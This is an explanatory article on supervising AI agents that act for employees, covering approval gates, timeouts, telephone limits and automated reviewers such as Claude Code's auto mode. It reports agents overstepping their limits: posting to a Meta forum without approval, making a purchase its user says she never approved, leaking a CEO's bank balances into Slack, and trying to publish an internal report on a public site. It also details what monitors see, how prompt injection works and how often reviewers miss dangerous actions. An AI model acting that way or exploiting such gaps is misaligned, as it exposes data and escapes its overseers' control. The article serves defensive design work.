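# Supervising AI agents that act for employees: approval gates, kill switches and monitoring by colleagues

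## What it means for an agent to act for an employee

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Some employees now let agents do part of their office work, such as answering email, posting in the company chat, booking meetings or telephoning a supplier, sometimes while the employee is away. The employee, a colleague or a manager can supervise the agent by approving its actions beforehand, stopping it or checking its work. Some companies also have a second AI system do part of the approving.

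### How an agent works

No definition of an agent is generally accepted. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, describes most agents as planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to text. A language model cannot send an email on its own. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other programs, called tools, and running it in a loop.

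Suppose a supplier emails to ask whether a delivery can come on Thursday. The agent's software passes the email to the model, along with the employee's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to read Thursday's calendar. Software outside the model carries out the request and returns the calendar entries as text. The model then outputs a request to send a specific reply, and the process repeats until the model makes no more requests. Each request is a tool call, and tool calls matter for supervision because the agent affects the outside world only through them. A program placed between the model and the mail system can record a call, hold it until somebody approves it, or refuse it, without anyone having to understand what happened inside the model.

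IMDA distinguishes between what an agent can do and how freely it can do it. An agent's "action-space" is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its "autonomy" is the degree to which it can choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that can read a mailbox but has no permission to send has a small action-space, however loose its instructions. Agents that operate a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard have a very large one. They can do nearly anything a person could do at the same desk, so an employer can learn little about them from a list of permitted tools.

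### Access to mail, chat, calendar and telephone

A mail system accepts tool calls only from authorized programs. Usually the employee authorizes the agent's software by signing in, reviewing the permissions it requests (to read mail, send mail or change the calendar) and approving them. The company's identity service then issues an access token, a digital credential that the software attaches to each tool call and that works until it expires or someone revokes it. The agent never needs the employee's password. Chat and calendar systems work in much the same way, and permission to read is commonly separate from permission to send or change.

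For a telephone call, the agent's software also needs an account with a calling service, a program that turns the other person's speech into text for the model, and a synthetic voice for the replies. The voice can be a copy of a real person's. For The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), the reporter Sarah Kessler called "Lennybot", the AI double of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, and asked for advice about an imaginary peanut brittle company. A voice much like Rachitsky's asked who her customers were and then disputed her answer.

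What other people see depends on whose account the agent uses. Under delegated access, the agent has permission to use the employee's own accounts. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, the documentation for a product still in preview, the agent then acts as if it were the user, with the user's permissions. An email it sends comes from the employee's address, and unless the agent adds a label, a colleague has no obvious way to tell it from one the employee typed.

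The alternative is to give the agent its own account. In Microsoft's version, the agent has a separate mailbox, file storage and a place in the organisational chart, and colleagues can mention it by name in chat. The company directory marks it as an agent. The account has no password. If an administrator deletes the agent, its account is also deleted, and human accounts are unaffected.

Microsoft recommends delegated access where possible for data that belongs to a user, because the agent then cannot reach more than the user may. IMDA has a similar rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they hold themselves. The weakness of delegated access is that if the log shows only the employee's name, nobody can later tell from it whether the employee or the agent sent a message. One remedy Microsoft describes is to exchange the user's token for one that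 carries both the agent's identity and the user's permissions. This helps an investigator with access to the logs, but a colleague reading the message may still see only the employee's name.

Some companies may take a shortcut and give the agent an ordinary staff account, as if it were a new hire. Microsoft advises against this, saying that security rules built for human sign-ins do not apply correctly to agents and that routine clean-ups of staff accounts can cut off an agent's access by mistake. Its own scheme gives each agent a human "sponsor", who answers for it on the business side and decides matters such as whether it should keep running. Microsoft sells the identity system it recommends, but its point about human sign-ins doesn't depend on whose product a company buys.

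An agent that covers for an employee on leave does not fit neatly into this scheme. Microsoft associates delegated access with agents that help a signed-in user on demand, and a separate agent identity with agents that run in the background. The covering agent runs in the background, but the mail it has to answer is in the absent employee's mailbox. The company can either keep the delegated access active during the leave or redirect the mail to an account that visibly belongs to the agent. Keeping the delegated access is more convenient, but it makes colleagues more likely to mistake the agent for the employee.

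### What people use them for

Published examples so far are few and lack detail. In CBS News' *Can an AI agent cover for you while you're at the beach?*, the consulting firm Korn Ferry says some companies, which are not named, have started to use agents for basic correspondence, scheduling and other administrative work while staff are on holiday. Bryan Ackerman, who heads AI strategy at the firm, mostly emphasises modest tasks: summarising email and meeting transcripts, coordinating documents, "light email writing", and showing the team what falls due while a colleague is out. Much of this is reading and summarising, which carries less risk than writing to people.

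Richard Skellett, chief analyst at the technology consultancy Bloor Research, built "Digital Richard", a text-based model of himself that draws on his meetings, research and presentations to answer questions for him at any hour. HRD's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?* reports that the firm now offers such a copy to every new employee, that one analyst used theirs to manage a phased retirement, and that another's copy covered a maternity leave without a temporary hire. The maternity leave is the closest of these examples to a long unattended absence, but the report has no detail on which tasks the copy took over or who checked them. Skellett is enthusiastic ("100 times faster than me"), but he is describing his own invention. Bloor's research director, Cheney Hamilton, is more wary in *‘Digital Me’ is turning human capability into corporate assets* and urges HR departments to address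 who owns the value that such copies create.

Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Circle, trained an agent on his interviews, public writing and internal communications. According to The Straits Times, he first used it to help him write drafts. He liked the result enough to open it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can now try an idea on the agent before they bring it to him.

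According to these accounts, the copies at Bloor and Circle mostly answer people who come to them with a question. Those people know they are dealing with software, and some of them mind. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his AI double for student meetings, but the students wanted to meet him. When an agent answers an absent employee's mail, however, the senders wrote to a person and may assume that a person replied.

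### Who presses send

Allaire's agent began as a drafting aid and later talked with staff in his place. This changed his role but hardly changed the agent's task. When an agent drafts and the employee sends, the employee can read every word before anyone else does, so a bad draft does harm only if they send it.

Supervision becomes harder once the agent sends its own messages while the employee watches. The employee might follow a chat thread, pause the agent when a reply goes wrong, and take over the conversation. By then the reply may already have reached the recipient, so the employee is mostly protecting the rest of the exchange. The arrangement also assumes that the employee is watching, which is a large assumption because they took on the agent to free themselves for other work.

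When an agent sends messages while the employee is away, nobody is watching unless someone has arranged it. The employee can influence the agent's work only through the instructions and permissions they left behind, and by correcting mistakes when they return. Mark Beare of the security firm Malwarebytes told CBS News that giving an agent administrative control "while you're not present" raises concerns. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat services such as Telegram and Slack, and IMDA advises companies to avoid leaving it unsupervised for extended periods.

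### Before, during and after

A person can supervise an action before it happens, while it is happening, or afterwards. Beforehand, they can approve one email or a whole plan, or rule out certain actions. During the action, they can watch, pause the agent or take over. Afterwards, they can read the record, correct mistakes and change the agent's permissions.

How useful it is to check an agent's work before, during or after an action depends on whether anyone can undo the action. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule after an error, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It classes sending communications as irreversible, along with making payments and permanently deleting data, and suggests human approval before such actions. By this standard, much of what an absent employee's agent does should be checked in advance. That seems too strict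 for an email saying "Thanks, received" but about right for one that accepts a price. Supervision during the action is limited by speed, because an agent can finish several steps before a person has read the first. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a report by an international group of researchers, also links an agent's autonomy to the difficulty of intervening before a failure does harm.

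A company can choose a different moment for human review of each kind of action. Dayos, an automation company whose account of its own practice appears in IMDA's guidance, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. IT tickets are easier to sort this way than correspondence, where a routine thread can turn into a negotiation within one reply.

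A "human in the loop", in the strict sense, must act before the agent can take a given step. A "human on the loop" monitors the agent while it proceeds by itself, and can step in. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement that roughly span the two. At the first level, people approve every action; at the second, only significant steps such as a payment; at the third, only critical ones such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the agent needs no approval and the human "observes". The fourth level also allows for audits after the fact, but an auditor who reads the log days later is not on the loop in any useful sense, because they cannot step in while the agent is acting.

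Everyday usage of "human in the loop" is looser still. Beare describes a human in the loop who corrects poor work, which could happen after the work is done. In *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, says that the human is in the loop with a chatbot, whereas an agent can work on a problem for hours or days. When a company promises a human in the loop, it helps to ask when that human acts and what they can still prevent.

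### Maya's two weeks

An invented example combines these choices. Maya, who buys parts for a manufacturer, is on leave for two weeks. Her agent answers her chat messages and email, books and moves meetings, and telephones suppliers with a synthetic voice. It has delegated access to her mail, chat and calendar, so its messages go out under her name. It makes calls through a separate service. Her instructions are to answer routine questions and keep deliveries on schedule. On the fourth day, a supplier offers to deliver early at a higher price if the company confirms by five o'clock.

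People disagree first about who should approve the reply. If Maya has to do it, she is not really on leave. A colleague who does it for her takes on part of her job and may start approving requests without reading them as they pile up. A second AI system could check the reply within seconds, but that would leave the supervision to software.

They also disagree about who should be able to stop the agent. Maya has the best claim to that power, but she is the person least likely to notice a problem. A colleague who receives a strange message from the agent is better placed to notice one. But if anyone in the office can stop the agent, someone could do so by mistake and leave the supplier waiting for an answer.

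Maya's colleagues and suppliers have an interest in knowing that they are dealing with software, and her manager has an interest in a record of what the agent agreed to. But that record could expose Maya's private correspondence, including messages from people who believed only she would read them.

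## The view that a person should approve each consequential action

One way to handle the supplier's offer to Maya is an approval gate, software that holds the agent's reply until a person approves, edits or rejects it. Supporters of gates rarely want one for every action the agent takes. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a security guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends pausing the agent only where a person's judgement would change the outcome, because people who must approve everything start to approve without reading.

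### The case for asking first

Rejecting a bad draft takes a few minutes, whereas a sent message is hard to take back. Some mail and chat systems let the sender recall or delete one, but by then the recipient may have read it, forwarded it or acted on it. If Maya's agent accepts the higher price, the supplier may load the lorry within the hour, and an email asking them to ignore the last one would probably start an argument about whether she had agreed.

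Another argument for approval is that the employee knows better than the agent what she meant. Maya told her agent to keep deliveries on schedule, but she didn't specify whether to do so at any price. She wrote the instruction before the offer existed, so even a more capable model could only make a better guess at what she meant.

People who use personal agents already run into this problem. In Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, says her agent went ahead and booked a restaurant table for an evening when she had other plans, even though it had information about those plans. She had to have it cancel the table and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head, which the restaurant did. She says the agent works perfectly 90% of the time. That is one user's impression, but an agent that got 90% of its emails right and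 sent 40 a day would get about four wrong.

In TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue*, a columnist takes the strictest position. The columnist would want an assistant with access to money to check before each action and never treat an earlier remark as consent to a new transfer, and accepts that this removes some of the appeal of an autonomous agent. The argument is about bank accounts, but it fits an employee on leave rather well, since everything Maya told her agent dates from before she left.

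All of this assumes that the person at the gate will notice a bad message, which experiments on human reviewers put in some doubt.

### How a gate works

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software kit, describes an approval check that runs before the software executes a tool call from the model. The call might be a request to send an email, with the recipient, subject and text filled in. The developer can require approval every time the tool is called, or write a rule that depends on the contents of the request. If the call needs approval and nobody has decided yet, the software records the request as pending and does not send the email.

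The agent's run then pauses, and the developer's application saves the state of the task, including the pending request and any approvals already given. The application can keep this in a database and shut the agent down while it waits. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a version that can wait for months. OpenAI warns developers to keep secrets out of the saved state unless they intend to store them. For Maya, the saved state could well include other people's emails, so it needs the same protection as her mailbox.

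Next, the software has to reach a reviewer. In one arrangement AWS describes, the paused task sends a token, a code that identifies this decision, to a separate approval application. The application notifies the reviewer, shows them the request, and returns the token with their yes or no. The reviewer never handles the agent's credentials.

The reviewer's options depend on the product. OpenAI's guide describes approving or rejecting an action, and a rejection can include a message to the model, such as "ask for the old price first". The model can then write a new draft, which needs its own approval. AWS describes a method called "return of control", in which the agent hands the whole tool call to the application, which can change the details before anything happens. A reviewer could therefore correct a sentence in an email and send it without another round of drafting and approval.

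Finally, the task resumes from where it stopped. This is difficult if the agent has already done part of the job. For agents that write and run small programs, Cloudflare's method runs the same program again from the beginning after approval. The software takes the results of completed calls from a log, executes the newly approved call, and continues. Without the log, a program that had emailed two suppliers before pausing at the third would email the first two again.

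The gate has to be in the software that executes tool calls. If Maya only writes "ask me before you send anything" in her instructions, the model may still output a request to send, and the mail system will accept it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that, in a chain of agents, some automatic checks run only for the first agent or only for the one that produces the final answer. It advises developers to put checks next to the tool that has the outside effect.

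Maya's agent can read her inbox. If an approval request arrives there as an email with a link, and the agent can open links, it might approve its own message. The request should go to an application for which the agent has no login, such as one on Maya's or her deputy's phone.

### Which actions need approval

AWS suggests letting an agent read without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to financial transactions, deletions and external communications. Cloudflare's guide has a similar list, but neither guide includes measurements showing that these are the right boundaries. Both agree with IMDA, which classes the same kinds of action as irreversible.

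Reversibility is a natural first test of which actions need approval, but it does not distinguish one email from another. The audience helps distinguish them, because a wrong answer to one colleague is easier to contain than the same answer on a company-wide forum, and a message to a customer may be impossible to contain. Sensitivity matters even when the audience is small, because a single recipient may be someone who should not see a salary or a medical note.

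Cost is the easiest of the four to turn into a rule. According to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents*, the payments company Stripe lets businesses decide when an agent needs a person's approval to move money. Vlad Stan, who runs the children's platform Kubrio alone with the help of agents, plans to have his agent pay contractors but will approve every payment himself.

Approval rules based on cost can still miss some purchases. Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked her agent to suggest alternatives. The agent sent her a link to approve its choice, a bikini, and then bought it, although she says she never approved. According to her, the approval links applied only to credit cards, and this purchase used store credit. The gate's designer had apparently tied approval to the payment method, but Benning cared about the purchase itself. An office agent could have the same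 gap if it needed approval to send emails but not chat messages.

AWS also advises against letting a language model decide which requests are risky if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent. A supplier's email could contain text designed to make the model classify a price increase as routine. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision, based on the type of action and on signals such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. A model may assess the risk first, but the fixed rules then check its assessment.

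This advice is easier to follow for payments than for correspondence. A fixed rule can check whether an amount exceeds a limit or a recipient is outside the company, but it cannot reliably determine whether "Thursday works for us" confirms a coffee or accepts a contract term. One solution is to let the agent send a few exact texts that Maya approved before she left, and to route anything it composes itself to a person. Software can enforce this because it only needs to check whether a message matches an approved text.

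### What the reviewer sees and approves

A request that reads "Maya's agent wants to send an email. Allow?" gives the reviewer nothing to judge. AWS lists this as a common mistake and says the request should present the proposed action with the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences, and highlight the key factors. OpenAI recommends showing less, at least for cybersecurity work, where it advises giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it.

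OpenAI's more limited approach seems better for office messages when the reviewer is a colleague, because the full context may include private correspondence. The reviewer of a price acceptance needs the complete text, the recipient's address, the supplier's offer and the current price. The reviewer of a chat post needs a line such as "12 people will see this" as well as the channel's name, because "Leadership" and "Leadership-family" are easy to confuse on a phone. The agent's own explanation is useful but deserves some suspicion, since a model that has misunderstood the task will repeat the misunderstanding in its explanation.

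An approval should also cover only what the reviewer saw. Cloudflare's software records the pending action and its details before it pauses, so the approval can apply to that recorded action. If the agent later changes the recipient or even one sentence, the message should go back to the reviewer. It should also go back if the situation changes. Suppose Maya's deputy approves an acceptance at 3.30 p.m., but the supplier raised the price again at 3.20. The wording hasn't changed, but the message now accepts a different offer from the one the deputy considered. The software can prevent this by cancelling any pending approval when a new message arrives in the thread.

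Most products let users avoid repeated approval requests. OpenAI's kit has an "always approve" option, which approves the same tool for the rest of the run. This is harmless for a tool that looks up the weather, but for a tool that sends email, one tap would approve every later email in that run, regardless of recipient or content. AWS says that companies should not issue permissions this broad, because they remove human oversight from an entire class of actions. It recommends standing approvals that cover one specific command, pattern of details or resource, that someone can revoke, and that exclude higher-risk actions or require regular reconfirmation.

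The same problem arises on a smaller scale with agents that operate a screen. OpenAI notes that one approval can cover a batch of actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking. A reviewer who sees "move, click" learns little unless the display also shows what the agent will click, such as a "Send" button.

### Who may approve, and what silence means

Maya knows what she meant, but she is on leave. A colleague in purchasing knows less about her intentions but more about this week's stock, and may be the better judge of a price. Only Maya can decide how to handle a message from her former manager about a reference. A company should therefore assign approvals by subject, and decide in advance who takes over when the first reviewer doesn't answer. Cloudflare shows how to require several approvers for sensitive actions and prevent one person from approving twice. AWS recommends logging who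 approved what, when the request reached them and when they answered. A company can also use this log to spot reviewers who approve long emails too quickly to have read them.

Some approval requests will get no answer. The software can then wait forever, send the message anyway, or treat silence as a refusal. AWS recommends a time limit followed by a safe fallback, typically blocking the action. OpenAI gives the same advice for cybersecurity work. Cloudflare's sample code either escalates the request or rejects it.

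If a message is serious enough to need approval, an unanswered request should count as a refusal, because sending a bad message can do much more harm than delaying a good one. Suppose 100 requests go unanswered, 95 for good messages and five for bad ones. Treating silence as approval sends the five bad messages unread, while treating it as refusal delays the 95 good ones. Sending them all is better only if a bad message does less than 19 times as much harm as a delay. That may be true of acknowledgements and meeting reminders, but those don't need an approval gate.

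Approvers are also most likely to leave a request unanswered at night, at weekends and on holidays, when a mistake would go uncorrected for longest. If no answer counted as approval, the gate would offer the least protection at those times, and an outsider who wanted the agent to send something foolish would be more likely to succeed by writing on a Friday evening.

Refusal can also do harm, as when a supplier's offer lapses or a contract renews because nobody cancelled it in time. The remedy is to involve more people before the deadline. In Cloudflare's example of an expense claim, the software reminds the reviewer after four hours and notifies a manager after 24, which would not help with an offer that ends at five o'clock today. For correspondence, the software should schedule these alerts by counting back from the other party's deadline. It must also prevent anyone from approving an expired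 request, so that a deputy who taps "approve" at six does not accept an offer that ended at five.

When a person rejects a tool call, the software notifies the model, which then continues with the task. This procedure doesn't prevent the model from trying the same action by chat or telephone, so the gate has to cover every channel through which the agent could accept the offer.

### Why telephone calls are different

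An agent phones a supplier through a tool call, which an approval gate can hold like any other. Once the supplier answers, they hear the agent's words without anyone reviewing them first. A spoken sentence lasts perhaps five seconds, and few people would stay on the line while a reviewer read each one before the agent said it.

The person therefore approves the call as a whole. They decide whom the agent may call, for what purpose, which facts it may disclose, what it must not agree to and when it should hand over to a human. For example, Maya's agent might be allowed to ask whether Thursday's delivery is still on time but not to discuss price.

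During the call, a supervisor can listen or follow a live transcript, and cut in if the conversation goes wrong. They hear a bad sentence at the same time as the supplier, so they can correct it but not prevent it. They can, however, approve or reject the agent's tool calls during a live voice session, according to OpenAI's *human in the loop*, the Python edition of the company's guide. If the agent tries to enter an order in the purchasing system while it is talking, the software can hold the order, but it does not stop the agent from telling the supplier "yes, we'll take it".

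The safest limit is to bar the agent from making commitments during a call. It can say that the company will confirm in writing, and the written confirmation then goes through the usual approval gate. The model might not follow this instruction when a salesperson pushes for an answer, which is a reason to have somebody listen to the call. If nobody is free to listen, Maya's company could restrict the agent to email or to calls that ask for information.

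### The Meta forum post

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), reported that only the engineer should have seen the answer.

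The answer was wrong. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that the employee who had asked the question followed the answer, and for almost two hours engineers could access data about employees and users they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

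A gate on forum posts would have shown the engineer the draft and where it would be posted. An engineer who wanted a private analysis would very likely have refused to publish it. It is much less certain that they would have spotted the technical error, because people tend to ask an agent for analysis when they don't know the answer. They might have found the analysis plausible and posted it themselves. The Verge noted that a human might have tested the advice before sharing it, and that it was unclear whether the engineer had planned to post an answer publicly.

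Meta's spokesperson emphasized that the agent had only answered a question, that a label identified the post as automated, and that the employee who followed the advice could have made other checks. Meta has an obvious interest in this account, but the exposure did require a person to act on the advice, and an employee told The Information, according to Privacy Guides, that other security issues had contributed to the severity. An approval gate on the forum would have removed one of the causes. A second gate, on changes that affect access to sensitive data, would have been closer to the harm and would also have caught bad advice from a human.

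### The bank balances in Slack

Shane Mac, chief executive of XMTP Labs, had been using Grok Bot, an always-on agent from SpaceXAI, since August 2026. He told Mint that he kept two bots. "Personal CFO" had read-only access to his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" had access to his work Slack. An employee sent him a screenshot of a message in the team's Slack that showed his account balances, the costs of a house project, and his regular payments for Netflix and car insurance. "I thought I had things set up as separate, personal and work," Mac said.

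Accounts of the cause differ. Mint reports that the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and that Mac wrote in a follow-up post that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute that relies on the technology magazine t3n, says the finance bot passed the data to the second bot, which posted it under Mac's name in a channel for executives because the first bot's title was "CFO". In that account, the post was visible for about two hours, and Mac stressed that nobody had asked for it. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, reports that the agents shared one cloud computer. The shared computer would explain how the data reached the second bot, and the similar names or the "CFO" title would explain where it went next. It remains unclear whether Mac gave an ambiguous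 instruction or none at all. Mac said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

An approval gate on Slack posts would almost certainly have stopped this one if it had shown Mac the text and the channel, because he needed no expertise to see that his bank balance did not belong there. He might still have approved a request that read only "Post monthly summary to executives?", and any post might have gone out if he had earlier tapped "always approve" for Slack.

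An approval gate on the finance bot, however, would have done nothing, because the bot could only read, and AWS's baseline lets agents read without approval. The danger came from combining one bot's permission to read with another's permission to post, so a company that reviews each agent separately could approve both. According to Heute, Mac responded by disconnecting all his personal accounts for the time being. That is cruder than a gate, but it doesn't depend on anyone reading a request carefully.

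The product's design also conflicts with frequent approval. The maker, also known as xAI, advertises that its bots become more proactive over time and learn when to contact the user and when to keep going. A user who wants to approve each consequential action would not want the model to make that decision.

### Maya's agent behind a gate

Maya's deputy, a colleague in purchasing, has agreed to supervise her agent during her two weeks away. The company could sort the agent's actions as follows.

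| Action | Rule | Reason | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read work mail, chat and calendar, and draft replies | Allowed | Nothing leaves her accounts, provided no other agent can read the drafts | No approval needed |
| Move an internal meeting | Allowed | Colleagues can easily move it back | No approval needed |
| Send an existing contact one of a few fixed texts, such as "Thanks, received" | Allowed | Maya approved the exact words before she left | No approval needed |
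| Send a supplier a message the agent has composed | Gated to her deputy | The company cannot reliably unsend it | The draft expires, and the supplier gets a fixed text with the deputy's address |
| Accept a price or delivery date | Gated to her deputy | It commits the company, and the deputy knows the current stock | The request goes to the manager, then expires before the supplier's deadline |
| Telephone a supplier | Gated to her deputy, who sets the purpose and limits | Nobody can approve each sentence | No call |
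| Post in a channel that other departments read | Gated to her deputy | A mistake would spread quickly | The draft expires |
| Answer a personal message, or one about her pay | Gated to Maya | Only she can answer, and her deputy should not read it | The message waits until she returns |
| Accept an invitation to speak next month | Gated to Maya | It commits her own time | The organiser gets a fixed text with her return date |
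| Change a supplier's bank details, delete mail or send her files outside the company | Forbidden | An error could be severe, and all of it can wait or go to a person | No request goes out |
| Approve its own requests or change its own permissions | Forbidden | Either would remove the gate | No request goes out |

On the fourth day, the supplier's offer arrives at one o'clock, with an answer due by five. The agent sends the standard acknowledgement and drafts an acceptance, which the gate holds for approval. Maya's deputy receives the draft on their phone with the offer, the old price and the stock level. If they haven't answered by three, they get a reminder, and at four the request goes to Maya's manager. If nobody has answered by a quarter to five, the request expires. The company then misses the early delivery but keeps the one it had already arranged, at the old price.

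Suppose Maya's deputy does look at half past two and sees that the warehouse has enough parts for another three weeks. They change the acceptance to a polite refusal and approve it, all in about a minute. Maya's instruction to keep deliveries on schedule would have given the agent no reason to refuse.

Spending that minute on every message is harder. If the agent writes 30 emails to suppliers a day, the deputy has half an hour of careful reading each day on top of their own job, split into 30 interruptions. By the time Maya returns, that adds up to 300 approvals. The company could move more kinds of message into the "allowed" rows, but then more emails would go out under Maya's name without anyone having read them first.

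## The view that an automated reviewer should handle most approvals

Maya's deputy could also hand the day's 30 emails to an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Supporters of this arrangement still want a person to approve the agent's overall plan and settle the exceptions, while the reviewer checks the routine actions.

Most published evidence on automated reviewers concerns coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's computer. The best-documented reviewer is auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

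### The case for a separate reviewer

Supporters point out that manual approval can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that users say yes to 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that at OpenAI, a sizable minority of users let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command that began with "python". A Python program can do almost anything on a computer, so this permission leaves very little to approve. Supporters therefore compare the automated reviewer mainly with a tired person or no check at all, rather than with a careful person who reads everything.

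Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, against 3% of its individual requests. Some may have changed their minds about what they wanted, but a plan is also easier to judge than a single command. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent researches the task and writes a plan without editing the user's files. The user can then approve the plan and leave the individual actions to auto mode, approve it but check each edit personally, or send it back. Before her leave, Maya could likewise review a list of the suppliers her agent expects to hear from and what it plans to tell them.

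Trębacz and colleagues argue against letting the agent judge its own actions, because developers optimise it to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead, and its makers can test that decision in isolation.

An automated reviewer can also approve actions at night. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers, describes an engineer at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes to review. With manual approval, the agent would probably have stopped at its first request and waited for him to wake up.

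### How auto mode decides

Claude Code first checks whether an action needs review. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains, the software always allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and specific actions the user has approved in advance. It also allows edits to files inside the current project, because developers keep earlier versions and can inspect or reverse the changes. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip review.

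Most other actions, including commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to the reviewing model. The model first does a fast check, answering only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it finds nothing wrong, the action goes ahead. If it flags the action, it reasons through the same material before making a final decision. Few actions need this slower check, so the delay and cost stay low.

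The model follows a list of rules, which in March 2026 described more than 20 kinds of action to block. They cover destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. A company can add its own rules and name the services it trusts. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

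When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the decision. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. This limits how long an agent can keep attempting actions the user wouldn't want. If the model returns no verdict, the action doesn't run. AWS recommends the same rule for when a person doesn't answer an approval request.

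However, Claude Code can only return to the user if the user is there, and developers can also run it unattended. In March, Anthropic's software ended unattended runs that reached the limit. Anthropic's current documentation describes a looser rule: the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. An agent covering for Maya would need some way to reach her deputy, or it could keep attempting actions for the rest of her leave.

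### What the reviewing model sees

The reviewing model sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion earlier. AWS, by contrast, recommends showing human reviewers the agent's reasoning with each request.

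Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page or file, from what the reviewing model sees. An outsider can hide instructions in such material to hijack the agent, an attack called prompt injection. A separate scan checks the material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it finds an attack. If the agent follows the hidden instructions anyway, the reviewing model, which hasn't read them, judges only the resulting action.

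Anthropic chose to show the model only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, partly because of test results. When the model was also given the agent's explanations and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. One drawback of the compromise is that the model can't always determine where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the model can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

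### How often it is wrong

An automated reviewer's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows. Anthropic measured both rates in March on three sets of actions. The counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Test set | Error counted | Fast check alone | Fast and slow checks together |
|---|---|---|---|
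| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked a harmless action | About 850 (8.5%) | About 40 (0.4%) |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Allowed the action | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | About 9 (17%) |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed the action | About 18 (1.8%) | About 57 (5.7%) |

The slow check removes most of the false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. It reviews only actions that the fast check has flagged, so it can release a dangerous one by mistake but can't catch one that the fast check missed.

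The 17% is a share of overreaching actions, not of all the agent's actions. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 actions overreach. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer would stop about eight and allow two. It would also block about 40 harmless actions, so five in six blocks would be false alarms. Developers can tolerate this because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

With only 52 cases, chance could account for much of the 17% result, and a standard margin of error runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

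The company has since changed the reviewing model and given it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. In a later test by the safety organisation Apollo Research, the share of artificial attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Neither test repeats the one on real overreaching actions, so 17% remains the most relevant figure for an agent that goes too far while trying to do its task.

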